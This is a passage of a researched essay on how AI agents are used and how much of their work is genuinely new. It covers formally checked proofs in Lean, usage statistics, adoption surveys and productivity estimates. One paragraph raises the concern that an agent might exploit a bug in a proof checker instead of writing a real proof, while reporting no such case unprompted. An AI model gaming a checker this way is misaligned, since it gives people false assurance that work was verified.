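Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, shows how a theorem can be misstated in Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean uses the type ℕ, the natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. This makes the statement false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but nobody could prove it, so the author would soon notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the conditions contradict each other, for example by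 requiring a number to be both above 3 and below 3, Lean will accept a proof of almost any conclusion, because no number meets them.

The Riemann proof was safe in this respect. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project in which people had already written the formal statement for Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Experts had vetted the statement, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two separate tools matched it to the theorem in Alpöge's files. People therefore had to understand only the short statement and the definitions it depends on, and the computer could check the 17 million lines of proof.

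Other theorems need far more human reading. Axiom, an AI company, has announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of a kind of algebraic structure. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of those definitions.

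The Lean code that comes with a paper may not contain the paper's main result. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard counts 290 theorems among them that came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code does not state the main theorem. One paper claims to settle a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is a weaker result from the same paper. OpenAI did not claim otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily assume that the main result had been checked.

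The checker can have bugs too. Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that people began to wonder whether an agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. He has not seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to. He built a new checker that comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, and Lean's community used it on the Riemann proof.

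### Work that people still have to judge

In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that was meant to withstand quantum computers and was a candidate for an American standard. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the weakness. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, one researcher and the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found it with 60 hours of the model's work and about $100,000 of computing. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Breaking a key with 128 bits of strength takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, and halving the strength reduces that to about 2⁶⁴, or 18 billion billion.

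A computer can confirm that a forged signature works, but it is harder to confirm that an attack reduces an impractically large number of steps to a smaller one, because nobody can run the full attack. Cryptographers can test it on small keys, but they also have to read the argument. PostQuantum.com reported that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after publication, which is strong evidence that they found the argument convincing.

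Checking published research also depends partly on human judgement. When Schwartz and colleagues rechecked economics articles, a computer could find the discrepancies, but someone had to decide whether they mattered. Such checks also miss mistakes, and the error rates that Bianchi and colleagues measured on AI papers give a rough idea of how many. Excluding false alarms, their system found about 3.9 mistakes per paper. It caught 60% of planted mistakes. If real mistakes are as easy to find, each paper had about 6.5, and the system missed about 2.6 of them. These rates are good enough for a tool that suggests where to look, but an author could not treat a clean result as proof that a paper was sound.

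Interviews have no equivalent of a test. For *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (2025), Anthropic had Claude interview 1,250 professionals about how they used AI at work. Researchers set the goals and reviewed the questions, Claude held the conversations and chose the follow-up questions, and the researchers and Claude analysed the answers together. At 10 to 15 minutes each, the interviews would have taken a person between 210 and 310 hours, plus the time to arrange them. Computing is a small part of the cost. A 20-exchange interview that reaches 4,000 tokens needs at most 80,000 input tokens, or about 32 cents at the price of Opus 5.5.

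No computer can check whether the AI asked the right follow-up question or whether people described their work accurately. Participants described 65% of their AI use as collaboration and 35% as handing tasks over, while Anthropic's analysis of conversations with Claude had found a nearly even split. The participants may use AI differently from Claude's customers in general, or they may overestimate how much of the work they do themselves. More interviews would not settle this, because every participant could make the same mistake. The number of interviews also created a privacy problem, because Anthropic published the transcripts and an outside researcher identified some of the participants.

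### New work and old work done sooner

The Bun translation is the clearest example of new work, because the team's alternative was to keep fixing memory bugs one at a time. GitHub's case is less certain. Its owner, Microsoft, can afford to pay a team for a year or two, so Toub's claim that the rewrite was unaffordable probably means that the team had higher priorities. The interviews were partly new work, because a company that could not interview 1,250 people would probably have sent them a questionnaire and learned some of the same things.

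Mathematicians were already trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so agents helped them reach an old goal sooner. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft of a separate attempt by Alessandro Masullo, which still had problems. Experts were also already looking for weaknesses in HAWK, so agents sped up existing work there too. However, nobody would have written a proof in 17 million lines of Lean by hand.

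Buzzard was translating a modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean when Anthropic announced that one of its models had finished translating an older version of the proof, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026). Anthropic asked him to look at its code, which was 13 million lines long. His computer ran out of memory, and he could check that the code compiled only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

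These projects are not a fair sample of what happens when companies try to use agents on large jobs. Anthropic or its employees published the accounts of Bun, the Riemann proof, HAWK and the interviews, and GitHub sells the agent it used for its rewrite. The people in charge were also unusually well qualified. Sumner had written the first version of Bun, and Alpöge had been preparing to work on the Riemann hypothesis since he was a student. Bun also had the kind of test suite that few companies have.

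Failed attempts could eliminate the savings. If only one attempt in five at a project like Bun's succeeded, and each failure cost as much as the success, every finished translation would cost $825,000 in tokens. That is the same as paying three engineers $275,000 each for the year that Sumner thinks they would have needed. Nobody knows the real success rate, because companies can delete failed attempts without telling anyone.

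## Where are agents being used, and for what?

Most customers use AI for more ordinary work than translating Bun or proving the Riemann hypothesis. AI companies' records cover millions of requests, but only from their own customers. The tools that developers publish for agents give an idea of what agents can do, and surveys show how many businesses and workers use AI at all. Much of this evidence covers AI in general, because the people who collected it often couldn't separate agents from chatbots.

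### What customers ask Claude to do

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude. For each edition, Claude sorts a large sample of conversations into categories, and the researchers see the totals instead of the conversations. Anthropic reports separately on Claude.ai, its chat website, and its programming interface (API), which companies use to build Claude into their own software.

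In the September 2025 edition, Anthropic found that 77% of API use followed "automation" patterns, in which the customer hands over a task and takes the result with little discussion. Only 12% followed "augmentation" patterns, in which the customer works on something with Claude or learns from it. On Claude.ai the split was nearly even. These labels describe how the customer works with Claude, so a request to translate a paragraph counts as automation whether or not anyone would otherwise have translated it.

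Programming and related tasks rose from 44% of API use in August 2025 to 46% in November, according to the January 2026 edition, *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026). Office and administrative work, such as handling email and processing documents, grew by three percentage points to 13%. A second count in the same report gives 52% for programming and 15% for office work, so small changes between editions may not mean much. Fixing software errors was the most common single task, at one in ten API records.

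On Claude.ai, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of conversations in November to 19% in February 2026. This may not reflect businesses finding new uses. The March edition, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), attributes the fall partly to programmers moving from the chat website to Claude Code, the company's coding agent, whose traffic counts towards the API. New customers were also asking more personal questions, such as about sports results, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%.

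The API data has better evidence that business use is spreading beyond programming. Sales outreach, where Claude researches potential customers and drafts emails to them, at least doubled its share in three months, as did monitoring markets and proposing trades. The share of automation on the API fell sharply over the same period, and the report doesn't explain why. Claude Code had become a large part of the traffic, so the fall may reflect a change in the mix of customers rather than companies deciding to supervise Claude more closely.

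The latest edition, from June 2026, also records what Claude produces. Anthropic found that 17% of conversations in chat and Cowork (an agent for work other than programming) ended in an explanation, 15% in a document or report, and about a sixth in code or other technical work. People gave Claude more freedom in Claude Code, even for the same kind of output. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of discussion in chat or Cowork but a single instruction in Claude Code. Part of the difference remained when the products ran the same model, so how much people delegate seems to depend on the product as well as the model's abilities.

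Anthropic published a separate study of scientific research in November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports on 207,049 research sessions with Claude products other than Claude Code. Data analysis made up 33.7% of those sessions, or possibly of only the chat sessions among them, and 48.1% of sessions in Claude Code. Anthropic estimates that researchers spend 27.6% of their time on data analysis. The scientists it surveyed thought that coming up with ideas and gathering data mattered more to their results.

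### How often Claude succeeds

In the November 2025 data, Claude judged that it had succeeded in 67% of chat conversations but only 49% of API exchanges. Each API record is a single request and reply, often from the middle of a longer job, so Claude couldn't tell whether a later step had fixed a problem. The 49% is therefore not a success rate for companies' whole automated jobs. Claude was also rating its own work, although Anthropic compared its ratings with a person's on a small set of conversations.

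Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer, which offsets some of agents' cost advantage on long tasks. The data predates Claude Opus 4.5 and several later models, so the success rates are out of date.

Experience seems to help too. In February 2026, people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users, and 3 to 4 points more often when Anthropic compared people doing similar tasks. Experienced users may have learned to give better instructions. But people who got poor results may also have quit before six months, which would raise the success rate of the remaining group even if nobody had improved.

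### Why price seems to matter so little

Anthropic's API customers used Claude more for expensive tasks than for cheap ones in August 2025, mainly because programming is popular and uses many tokens. Among otherwise similar tasks, those that cost 1% more were used 0.29% less. At that rate, a 10% fall in a task's cost would increase its use by only about 3%, and customers would spend about 7% less on it.

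Total spending on AI has risen while token prices have fallen, so this estimate is a bad forecast of what happens when all prices drop. It compares different tasks at one moment, and Anthropic calls it preliminary. But weak sensitivity to token prices is to be expected if most of a task's cost is human time, as in the contract example.

Anthropic suggests that missing information holds companies back more than price does. A program's code is usually in one place, so a programmer can give an agent access to all of it. But a company that wants a sales plan for an important customer may need facts that only its sales staff know and have never written down. Across tasks, inputs that were 1% longer went with outputs that were 0.38% longer, so a task with twice the output tended to need about six times the input. Cheaper tokens do little to reduce the work of gathering that input, which is part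 of the specification cost.

### Records from other companies

Claude is popular with programmers, so its records might exaggerate how much AI use is programming. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, put several companies' published figures into the same occupational categories:

| Product | Period | Programming and mathematics | Office and administrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Copilot (Microsoft) | Jan–Sep 2024 | 7% | 13% |
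| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | May 2024–Jun 2025 | 37% | 8% |
| Comet (Perplexity) | Jul–Oct 2025 | 30% | 5% |
| Claude.ai | Nov 2025 | 36% | 8% |
| Claude API | Nov 2025 | 52% | 15% |
| OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models | May–Nov 2025 | 58% | 3% |

About 2% of the world's workers have programming and mathematics jobs, so the category is heavily overrepresented in every product in the table. The figures are only roughly comparable. OpenRouter's are shares of tokens, and Stein estimated ChatGPT's from a chart. Microsoft's method assigns a general activity such as writing to several occupations, which spreads its figures across them. Microsoft's and OpenAI's data are also old and come from chatbots rather than agents. Comet, an agent that uses a web browser, is the best comparison for agents outside programming, but programming and mathematics still made up almost a third of its requests.

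### The tools that developers give agents

Stein's own research was on the tools that agents use, which largely determine what an agent can do. A model that can only search can give someone bad advice, but one with access to their bank account can spend their money.

Most large AI companies support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to other software. Developers write small programs, called MCP servers, that each offer one or more tools, such as searching for concert tickets or sending an email. Stein searched two public sites and found 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein used a language model to sort the tools into those that read information, those that help an agent reason and those that act on the outside world. Fourteen experts labelled 100 tools each, and their labels matched the model's 81% of the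 time.

About 51% of the tools read information and 36% take actions. But the tools that take actions rose from 27% to 65% of developers' downloads over the 16 months, mostly because of tools that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer.

The 65% is a rough figure. Stein had download counts for only 3,854 of the servers, and a download doesn't show that an agent used the server. Stein also had to assume that each installation meant one use of every tool on the server. A browser server with 20 acting tools would count 20 times as much as a search server with one reading tool, even if each had one user. An agent can also use a browser's acting tools just to read web pages. The upward trend is more reliable than the 65% itself because the method stayed the same, though the trend would be too steep if newer servers bundle more acting tools.

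Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Finance, business management and customer service together had 18% of the tools but only about 5% of downloads. The download figures probably understate business use, because a bank that connects an agent to its own records has no reason to publish the tool. Smithery, one of the two sites, counts uses instead of downloads, and software's share there was 80%.

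Most of the tools that take actions are for medium-stakes jobs, such as administering computer systems. The medical tools that Stein found could process images, for example, but not authorise prescriptions. Finance is the main exception. The number of servers that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. AI has also made it easier to produce tools for agents. Over the same period, the share of new servers with signs of AI help in their code rose from 6% to 62%.

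### How many businesses and workers use AI

A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in December in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The rate was 19.8% in early May (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). In November 2025 the Bureau widened its question from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function, so the much lower figures from before then aren't comparable.

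Workers report more use than businesses do. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) describes a Gallup survey in which 53% of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% said they used it daily. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) cites a separate two-year study that put weekly use at 28%. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had some effect on their operating profit.

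The Census Bureau's figure of 25% of businesses and Gallup's figure of 53% of workers are compatible because most businesses are tiny and most people work for large ones. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, notes that firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of American firms but have 56% of the employees. For example, an economy could have 99 businesses with 8 employees each and one with 1,000. If the large business and 24 of the small ones used AI, 25% of businesses would use it, and they would employ 67% of workers. If four in five of those employees used AI at least occasionally, they would be 53% of all workers. The figures also differ because the Census Bureau asks about the past two weeks, while Gallup includes people who use AI a few times a year.

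McKinsey's 37% can't apply to American businesses as a whole, because AI can only affect a business's profit if the business uses it. The companies McKinsey surveyed must therefore use AI much more than the average American business. The 37% also includes companies where AI had any effect on profit, however small.

Surveys disagree even after accounting for company size. Allen cites a November 2025 survey of executives that implies 78% of the workforce is at firms that use AI. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), Census Bureau researchers also weighted their own survey by number of employees, but found only 32% for about the same time. Much of this gap probably comes from who answered and how they understood the question. Allen suggests that Census respondents may report only substantial use, and that executives may feel pressure to say their company uses AI. The 78% is better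 read as an upper limit on the share of workers with access to AI at work.

None of these surveys measures how much work agents do. A bakery that asked a chatbot for one advertisement in the past two weeks counts as a business that uses AI, just as Anthropic does. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents there worked six hours for every hour that employees worked.

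Surveys and usage records can seem to contradict each other. Two thirds of the AI-using firms in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* said they used AI only to assist with tasks, while most API use was automation. Part of the reason is that a company that sends Claude a million automated requests counts once in the survey, just like a company that sends ten, but makes up a much larger part of Anthropic's traffic.

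### New work in old categories

Anthropic and Stein sort work with O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of nearly 19,000 tasks in existing occupations. The model that sorts the conversations has to pick the closest task on the list, so it records any new kind of work as an existing task. If an agent read the 9,900 small contracts that nobody used to read, the model would probably classify that work as a task lawyers already do. The categories also don't show how large a task is. Anthropic points out that "debugging" could mean fixing a small error or reworking a whole program.

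Almost all the tasks in Anthropic's February 2026 sample had already appeared in earlier samples. Customers may still have been finding new uses for Claude, because uses are matched to a fixed list of tasks, and a use counts as new only if it matches a task on the list that nobody had yet given to Claude.

Data in the June edition suggest that people are doing work outside their usual jobs. Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users and linked their answers to their usage. Managers were 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Anthropic thinks managers use Claude mostly for other things. If a manager used it to build the dashboard that Osmani's developers never had time for, the session would count as programming, just as it would for a developer.

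The researchers can partly avoid the problem by using a program that groups similar requests without the list. When Anthropic did this in 2025, it found that about 5% of API traffic was for developing and testing AI systems. Such groups can reveal a new subject, but they don't show whether anyone did the work before. The usage records may therefore undercount new work, and researchers can't tell from them by how much.

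### Heavy users and light users

Software companies are among the heaviest users in both the surveys and the usage records. Lichtenberg reports that more than 60% of computing and publishing businesses use AI. In the Census Bureau's May figures, the rate was 34% in finance and insurance and about 14% in retail. Agriculture, transportation and construction also lag, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*.

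Programming is less dominant by number of businesses than by number of requests. Among firms that use AI, 52% use it in sales and marketing and 41% in IT. Many small firms need to write advertisements but have no programmers, and a single coding agent can send requests all day.

Software agents have less to do in industries built on physical work, but that doesn't explain why their use differs between office jobs. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) estimated that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. They also examined 43 sets of tasks that developers use to train and evaluate agents. Only 1.4% of the tasks involved management and 0.3% involved law, while programming dominated. The researchers think developers prefer tasks that are easy to describe and check. These figures don't measure actual use, but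 agents are probably best at the kinds of work developers train and test them on.

Large companies also use AI more. In May, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with less than 20% of those with four or fewer. One likely reason is that large firms can spread set-up costs over more work. Another is that a firm with thousands of employees is more likely to have somebody who uses AI, which is enough for it to answer yes in the survey.

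The evidence can't separate these explanations well, because programming has almost every advantage. The work is digital and easy to test, the information is in one place, and programmers know how to set up agents. Legal work and sales have fewer of these advantages, but Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's own staff processed more contracts and closed more sales per person as they adopted agents.

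## How much of what agents do would not have been done otherwise?

The counterfactual share is the proportion of AI-assisted work that nobody would have done without AI. A high share would support Levie's prediction that most tokens will go to things workers don't do today. The most direct estimate so far is 27%, from Anthropic's own employees.

### Anthropic's survey of its staff

For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. They estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude wouldn't have been done otherwise. Their examples included interactive dashboards, tedious documentation and tests, and exploratory work that wasn't worth doing by hand. One researcher ran many copies of Claude on the same problem at once, each trying a different approach.

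The employees also said they used Claude in 59% of their work. If both figures are right, about 16% of their work (27% of 59%) would not have been done otherwise.

Anthropic then looked at 200,000 records of its employees' Claude Code sessions from February and August 2025. In the August data, 8.6% of tasks were what the staff call "papercuts", small annoyances that people usually put off fixing, such as badly structured code or a missing shortcut for a common command. This figure can't be used to check the 27%, because much of the new work was bigger than a papercut and somebody would have fixed some of the papercuts eventually.

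About half of the respondents answered a post in the company's chat channels. The rest were among 207 people the researchers contacted directly, 31% of whom replied. People with strong opinions about Claude were probably more likely to answer. The survey also wasn't anonymous, and employees may not want to tell the company that its product adds little.

The best models at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which Anthropic has since replaced several times. Claude Code then took about 21 actions in a row before it needed a person, while the newest model can work for days. The share could now be higher or lower than 27%, because better agents make more neglected tasks worth doing but also take over more of the work that employees would have done anyway.

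### What "never attempted" means in the Perplexity data

*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, the June 2026 study of Perplexity's customers, also examined whether an agent changes what people attempt. Three of its four authors work for Perplexity. In the 10,000 matched pairs of requests, the agent worked for an average of 26 minutes per session and the Search chatbot for 33 seconds. With the assumed 10 minutes of human time added, a job takes 36 minutes with the agent, 87% less than the 269 minutes estimated for a person using Search.

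That comparison assumes the person would have finished the job. Somebody who asked Search for help might otherwise have spent four hours doing the work by hand, or might have given up. If they would have given up, the agent saved them no time. Instead, it took 10 minutes of their attention and gave them something they would not otherwise have had.

To study new work, the researchers took a separate sample of 5,000 people who used both products and randomly drew one agent request and one Search request from each. A language model matched every request to tasks from O*NET's list of nearly 19,000. A task counted as new if it appeared in the agent requests but not in the Search requests. By this measure, 23% of agent requests involved at least one new task, typically in building software and websites, writing manuals, or making charts and diagrams.

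The 23% comes from comparing the two pools of requests, not each person's agent use with that person's own history, so it isn't the share of requests in which people tried something for the first time. The sample includes only one Search request per person, so someone could have asked Search for the same thing many times without it being counted. The data also leaves out everything people did by hand, in other companies' products or by paying someone else. An accountant who had built spreadsheets for 20 years could count as doing new work the first time they asked the agent for one. And Search can't deliver a finished website, so people who wanted one had little reason to ask it.

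Luck also accounts for some of the new tasks. A task that comes up once in every 5,000 requests to each product has a 37% chance of being missing from a sample of 5,000 Search requests. Each agent request also matched more tasks on average (3.81, against 2.38 for Search), so rare tasks had more chances to appear in the agent sample. The researchers could have estimated the effect of luck by splitting a larger set of Search requests into two random halves and counting the tasks that appeared in only one half, but they report no such test.

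The result also depends on how finely O*NET divides work. When the researchers used a list of 2,087 broader activities, the share of agent requests with something new fell from 23% to 5%, and with 332 activities it fell below 1%. One of their examples of a new task is making charts of data analyses, but a task with almost the same wording appeared in 0.5% of Search requests.

People use the agent for different work than they use Search for. That same charting task appeared in 4.6% of agent requests, nine times its share in Search, a gap far too large to be chance. People who started using the agent also made about one more Search request a day than similar people who didn't, so the agent wasn't simply replacing Search, though they may have started because they had a busy project. None of this shows what they would have done without the agent.

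The researchers' interviews with 25 users come closer to answering this question. Several users had set up regular jobs to keep up with work they used to neglect, such as email backlogs and chasing unpaid invoices, and this work was at least partly new. Others used the agent for work that would otherwise have gone to outside specialists, and reported costs 120 to 750 times lower. In these cases the agent replaced the specialists, although the work probably felt just as new to the users. Twenty-five interviews are too few to tell which kind of use is more common.

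### Estimates from how much more people produce

Later research on software developers also found a lot of work that people say they couldn't have done before. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) sorted developers' descriptions of how AI had changed their work. In 45% of responses, developers described doing familiar work faster. Another 36.9% described work that AI had made possible by supplying skills or time they lacked, or by making an impractical project worthwhile. A further 12.4% described work that exists only because of AI, such as directing agents and setting standards for them. These are shares of responses, not of work done, so a developer who spent a year on routine bug fixes and built one ambitious prototype could have described the prototype.

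The share can also be estimated from productivity. If AI lets someone produce *u* times as much in the same hours, they could have produced only 1/*u* of their current output in that time without it, so the share is 1 − 1/*u*. For someone who produces twice as much, the share is half.

Between February and April 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders (METR, 2026). The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but the median estimates for value were lower. Respondents said they produced only 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI, depending on the wording of the question.

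Demirer and colleagues studied the GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers. According to *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, they found that autonomous agents raised coding activity by 180%, but that across the coding tools they studied, finished releases rose by only 30%. The table applies the formula to these figures and to the 50% productivity gain that Anthropic's employees reported in 2025.

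| Measure | Increase with AI | Part of current output that depends on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff's estimate of their productivity | 50% | 33% |
| Technical workers' estimate of their speed | 200% | 67% |
| Technical workers' estimate of their value | 40% to 100% | 29% to 50% |
| GitHub developers' coding activity | 180% | 64% |
| GitHub developers' releases | 30% | 23% |

The share ranges from 23% to 67%, depending on what counts as output. The GitHub figures suggest that much of the extra code never reaches a user, or at least hasn't yet. The extra output that Wilmers and colleagues found at Anthropic could be new work or the next items on an existing to-do list.

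All the rows except the GitHub ones depend on people's judgement, which can be badly wrong. In an early 2025 trial, METR found that developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by an average of 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who know about that result, reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the 2026 survey. METR also examined the seven people who had given at least two answers of tenfold or more. It could see public work from two of them, and judged that both had exaggerated.

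### Work done sooner, or by someone else

Anthropic's employees reported a 50% rise in productivity, which means that a third of their output depended on Claude, yet they classed only about 16% of their work as new. One likely explanation is that they expected to do the rest of that third eventually, even without Claude. A team that fixes 15 bugs a month instead of 10 may be working through a list that it would have finished a year later.

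Doing work sooner has some value, but usually less than doing work that would never have happened. Suppose an agent builds a tool that saves a team one hour a week for five years, or 260 hours. If the team would have built the tool itself a year later, the agent is responsible for only the first 52 hours. When a survey asks whether work "would have been done otherwise" without saying by when, each person has to choose a deadline. The share of work that wouldn't have happened within a month will be larger than the share that wouldn't have happened within five years.

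Agents can also shift work from one person to another. One Anthropic engineer, who normally worked on the parts of software that users don't see, built a complex user interface with Claude. The engineer said they could not have built it alone, certainly not on time. The work was new for the engineer, but a company that needed the interface might otherwise have given the job to a front-end specialist, in which case Claude replaced some of the specialist's work.

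The Perplexity researchers found signs of such moves. On average, 59% of people's agent requests were outside their main field, compared with 50% of their Search requests. Part of that gap comes from how the researchers defined a person's main field, which was the one they searched about most often. In the interviews, people without legal training said they had prepared legal work, and people without a technical background said they had built software. Some of them would otherwise have hired a lawyer or a programmer, and some would have gone without. To find out which, a researcher would have to ask whoever controls the budget, because the person using the agent may not know.

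Surveys can miss new work too. An engineer who used to write three tests for each feature and now gets thirty from an agent may say that the testing would have happened anyway. Anthropic's team for the first stage of training Claude used Claude Code mainly to build new features, and much of that work was running extra experiments. The tenth version of an experiment could count as new work or as more of the old work, depending partly on how new work is defined.

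### Why 27% of the tasks can be much less of the value

Newly viable tasks are worth less than the time a person would need to do them, so they tend to be worth less than the tasks people were already doing. Suppose a team finishes 100 tasks with agents, 27 of which it would not have done otherwise. That is 37% more than the 73 it would have finished alone. Each task would cost $200 of a person's time, or $20 with an agent, including checking. The 73 old tasks are each worth more than $200, and $500 on average. The 27 new ones are each worth between $20 and $200, and $110 on average.

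| | Tasks | Average value | Total value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would have been done anyway | 73 | $500 | $36,500 | 92% |
| Would not have been done | 27 | $110 | $2,970 | 8% |

The team completes 37% more tasks but produces only 8% more value. After paying for the agents, it gains $2,430 from the new tasks. If agents can also do all 73 old tasks at $20 each, the team saves $13,140 on those, more than five times as much. Most of the financial gain can therefore come from substituting agents on old tasks, even when over a quarter of the work is new.

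But people may also skip tasks because they are too busy, as with Osmani's dashboard, or because they lack the skills for a valuable job. If one of the 27 tasks were a job of that second kind worth $10,000, the new tasks would account for 26% of the total value instead of 8%. An average share therefore depends heavily on a few large projects, such as the translation of Bun, which a survey of typical tasks could easily miss.

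The same problem affects measurements of how much faster AI makes people. In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing code changes. A document takes one hour. A code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The engineer used to finish 4 documents and 0.8 code changes a day, and now finishes 4 of each.

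- With AI, the old workload would take 4.8 hours instead of 8, so the engineer is 1.67 times as fast at it.
- Without AI, the new workload would take 24 hours instead of 8, so the engineer is 3 times as fast at it.
- METR assumes that a day's value is the square root of documents times code changes. It rises from about 1.79 to 4, or 2.24 times.

If asked how much faster AI makes them, the engineer would probably think of their current workload and say three times, but the value of their work has risen by less. Workers in METR's survey also reported larger gains in speed than in value. The gain in value depends on how well one kind of work can replace another. Under a general formula in Cunningham (2025), the value of the engineer's work would rise to only 1.67 times its earlier level if documents and code were useful only in fixed proportions, and to more than 2.24 times if extra code could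 easily make up for missing documents.

METR makes a related criticism of an Anthropic estimate that Claude could raise productivity across the economy by about 17%. Anthropic estimated that Claude cuts the time needed for the requests people bring to it by 80%, then applied that saving to whole categories of work. A translator who brings Claude the paragraphs it handles best may save 80% of the time on those and much less on the rest of the job.

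The error can be enormous for tasks that nobody did before. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, use the term "Cadillac tasks" for tasks that people do a lot once AI makes them easy, but wouldn't have spent the time or money on before. One of the two started building apps for personal use when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. He had hardly built any when each would have taken months, which suggests that the apps weren't worth months of his time. Counting those months as time saved would therefore overstate the benefit.

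Suppose building an app used to take 100 hours and now takes one hour, and someone who had never built an app builds ten. The most useful app is worth 10 hours of their time to them, and the other nine are worth an average of 3 hours each. The apps are worth 37 hours and take 10 hours to build, a gain of 27 hours. Multiplying ten apps by the 99 hours saved on each gives 990 hours, nearly 37 times the actual gain. Economists would calculate the gain from the area under the person's demand curve, which shows how many apps they would build at each number of hours per app. This person would build none at 100 hours each, one at 10 hours, and ten at one hour.

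### An experiment that could settle it

METR has run something close to the experiment needed to answer this question, although it was trying to measure speed. In its early 2025 trial, experienced developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer when they could. A second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time by an estimated 18% for developers who had taken part before and 4% for new ones, but the estimates were so uncertain that AI could have slowed either group by 9%.

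METR (2026) warned in February that the new figures were unreliable, because developers were avoiding the half of the experiment in which they couldn't use AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided listing jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR had barred AI. METR therefore thinks it probably underestimated the speed-up.

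Tasks that developers abandon when they have to work without AI are missing data in a study of speed, but they count toward the counterfactual share, because the developers would have done them with AI. To measure that share, an experiment only has to record the tasks before anyone knows who will get AI and follow what happens to all of them.

Researchers could recruit a few hundred teams that don't yet use agents. Each team would list 100 tasks, including work it plans to do and work it would like done but doesn't expect to get to. Its manager would write down what each task is worth, who would normally do it and by when. The researchers would then give agents to a randomly chosen half of the teams for six months and compare what the two groups finished.

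Suppose that after six months the average team without agents has finished 60 tasks from its list and 5 others that came up along the way. The average team with agents has finished 80 from its list and 15 others, and used agents on 60 of these 95 tasks. It has done 30 more tasks than the team without agents, half the number that agents worked on, so the counterfactual share is about 50%. (People may have done some of the 30 by hand in time that agents saved them, but those tasks depended on the agents too.) If the teams without agents then finish 12 of the missing tasks over the next year, agents only brought those 12 forward, and the share falls to 30% (18 of 60). The values that managers wrote down in advance would show how much the remaining 18 tasks were worth.

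The researchers would need to assign whole teams rather than individuals, because colleagues pass work to each other. They would also have to count jobs that either group sent to contractors, because work that agents took from an outside designer would otherwise look new.

Keeping half the teams away from agents for 18 months would be the hardest part. METR considered assigning developers, rather than tasks, to the two groups. This would stop people from choosing tasks to suit the rules, but make them more likely to refuse to take part. For that reason, programmers are probably the wrong people to study now. Most American businesses still don't use AI, so the researchers could look for teams in insurance offices, wholesalers or small law firms, where going without agents for another year wouldn't change how people work. Agents would keep improving, so the result would apply to the models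 the teams used and might underestimate what newer ones add.

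## Will demand for work grow enough to keep people employed?

Levie expects companies to get far more done and to keep paying people to do it. The first could happen without the second, even if much of what agents do is new work. For example, a company that once paid ten lawyers to read 1,000 contracts could have agents read a million and keep only two of the lawyers.

### Jevons on coal

Levie's first prediction goes back to an argument about coal. In *The Coal Question* (1865), Jevons called it "a confusion of ideas" to hope that more efficient steam engines would make Britain's coal last longer. Efficient engines make power cheaper. As the computer scientist Cal Newport explains, Jevons expected people to find so many new uses for steam that they would burn more coal overall, and they did.

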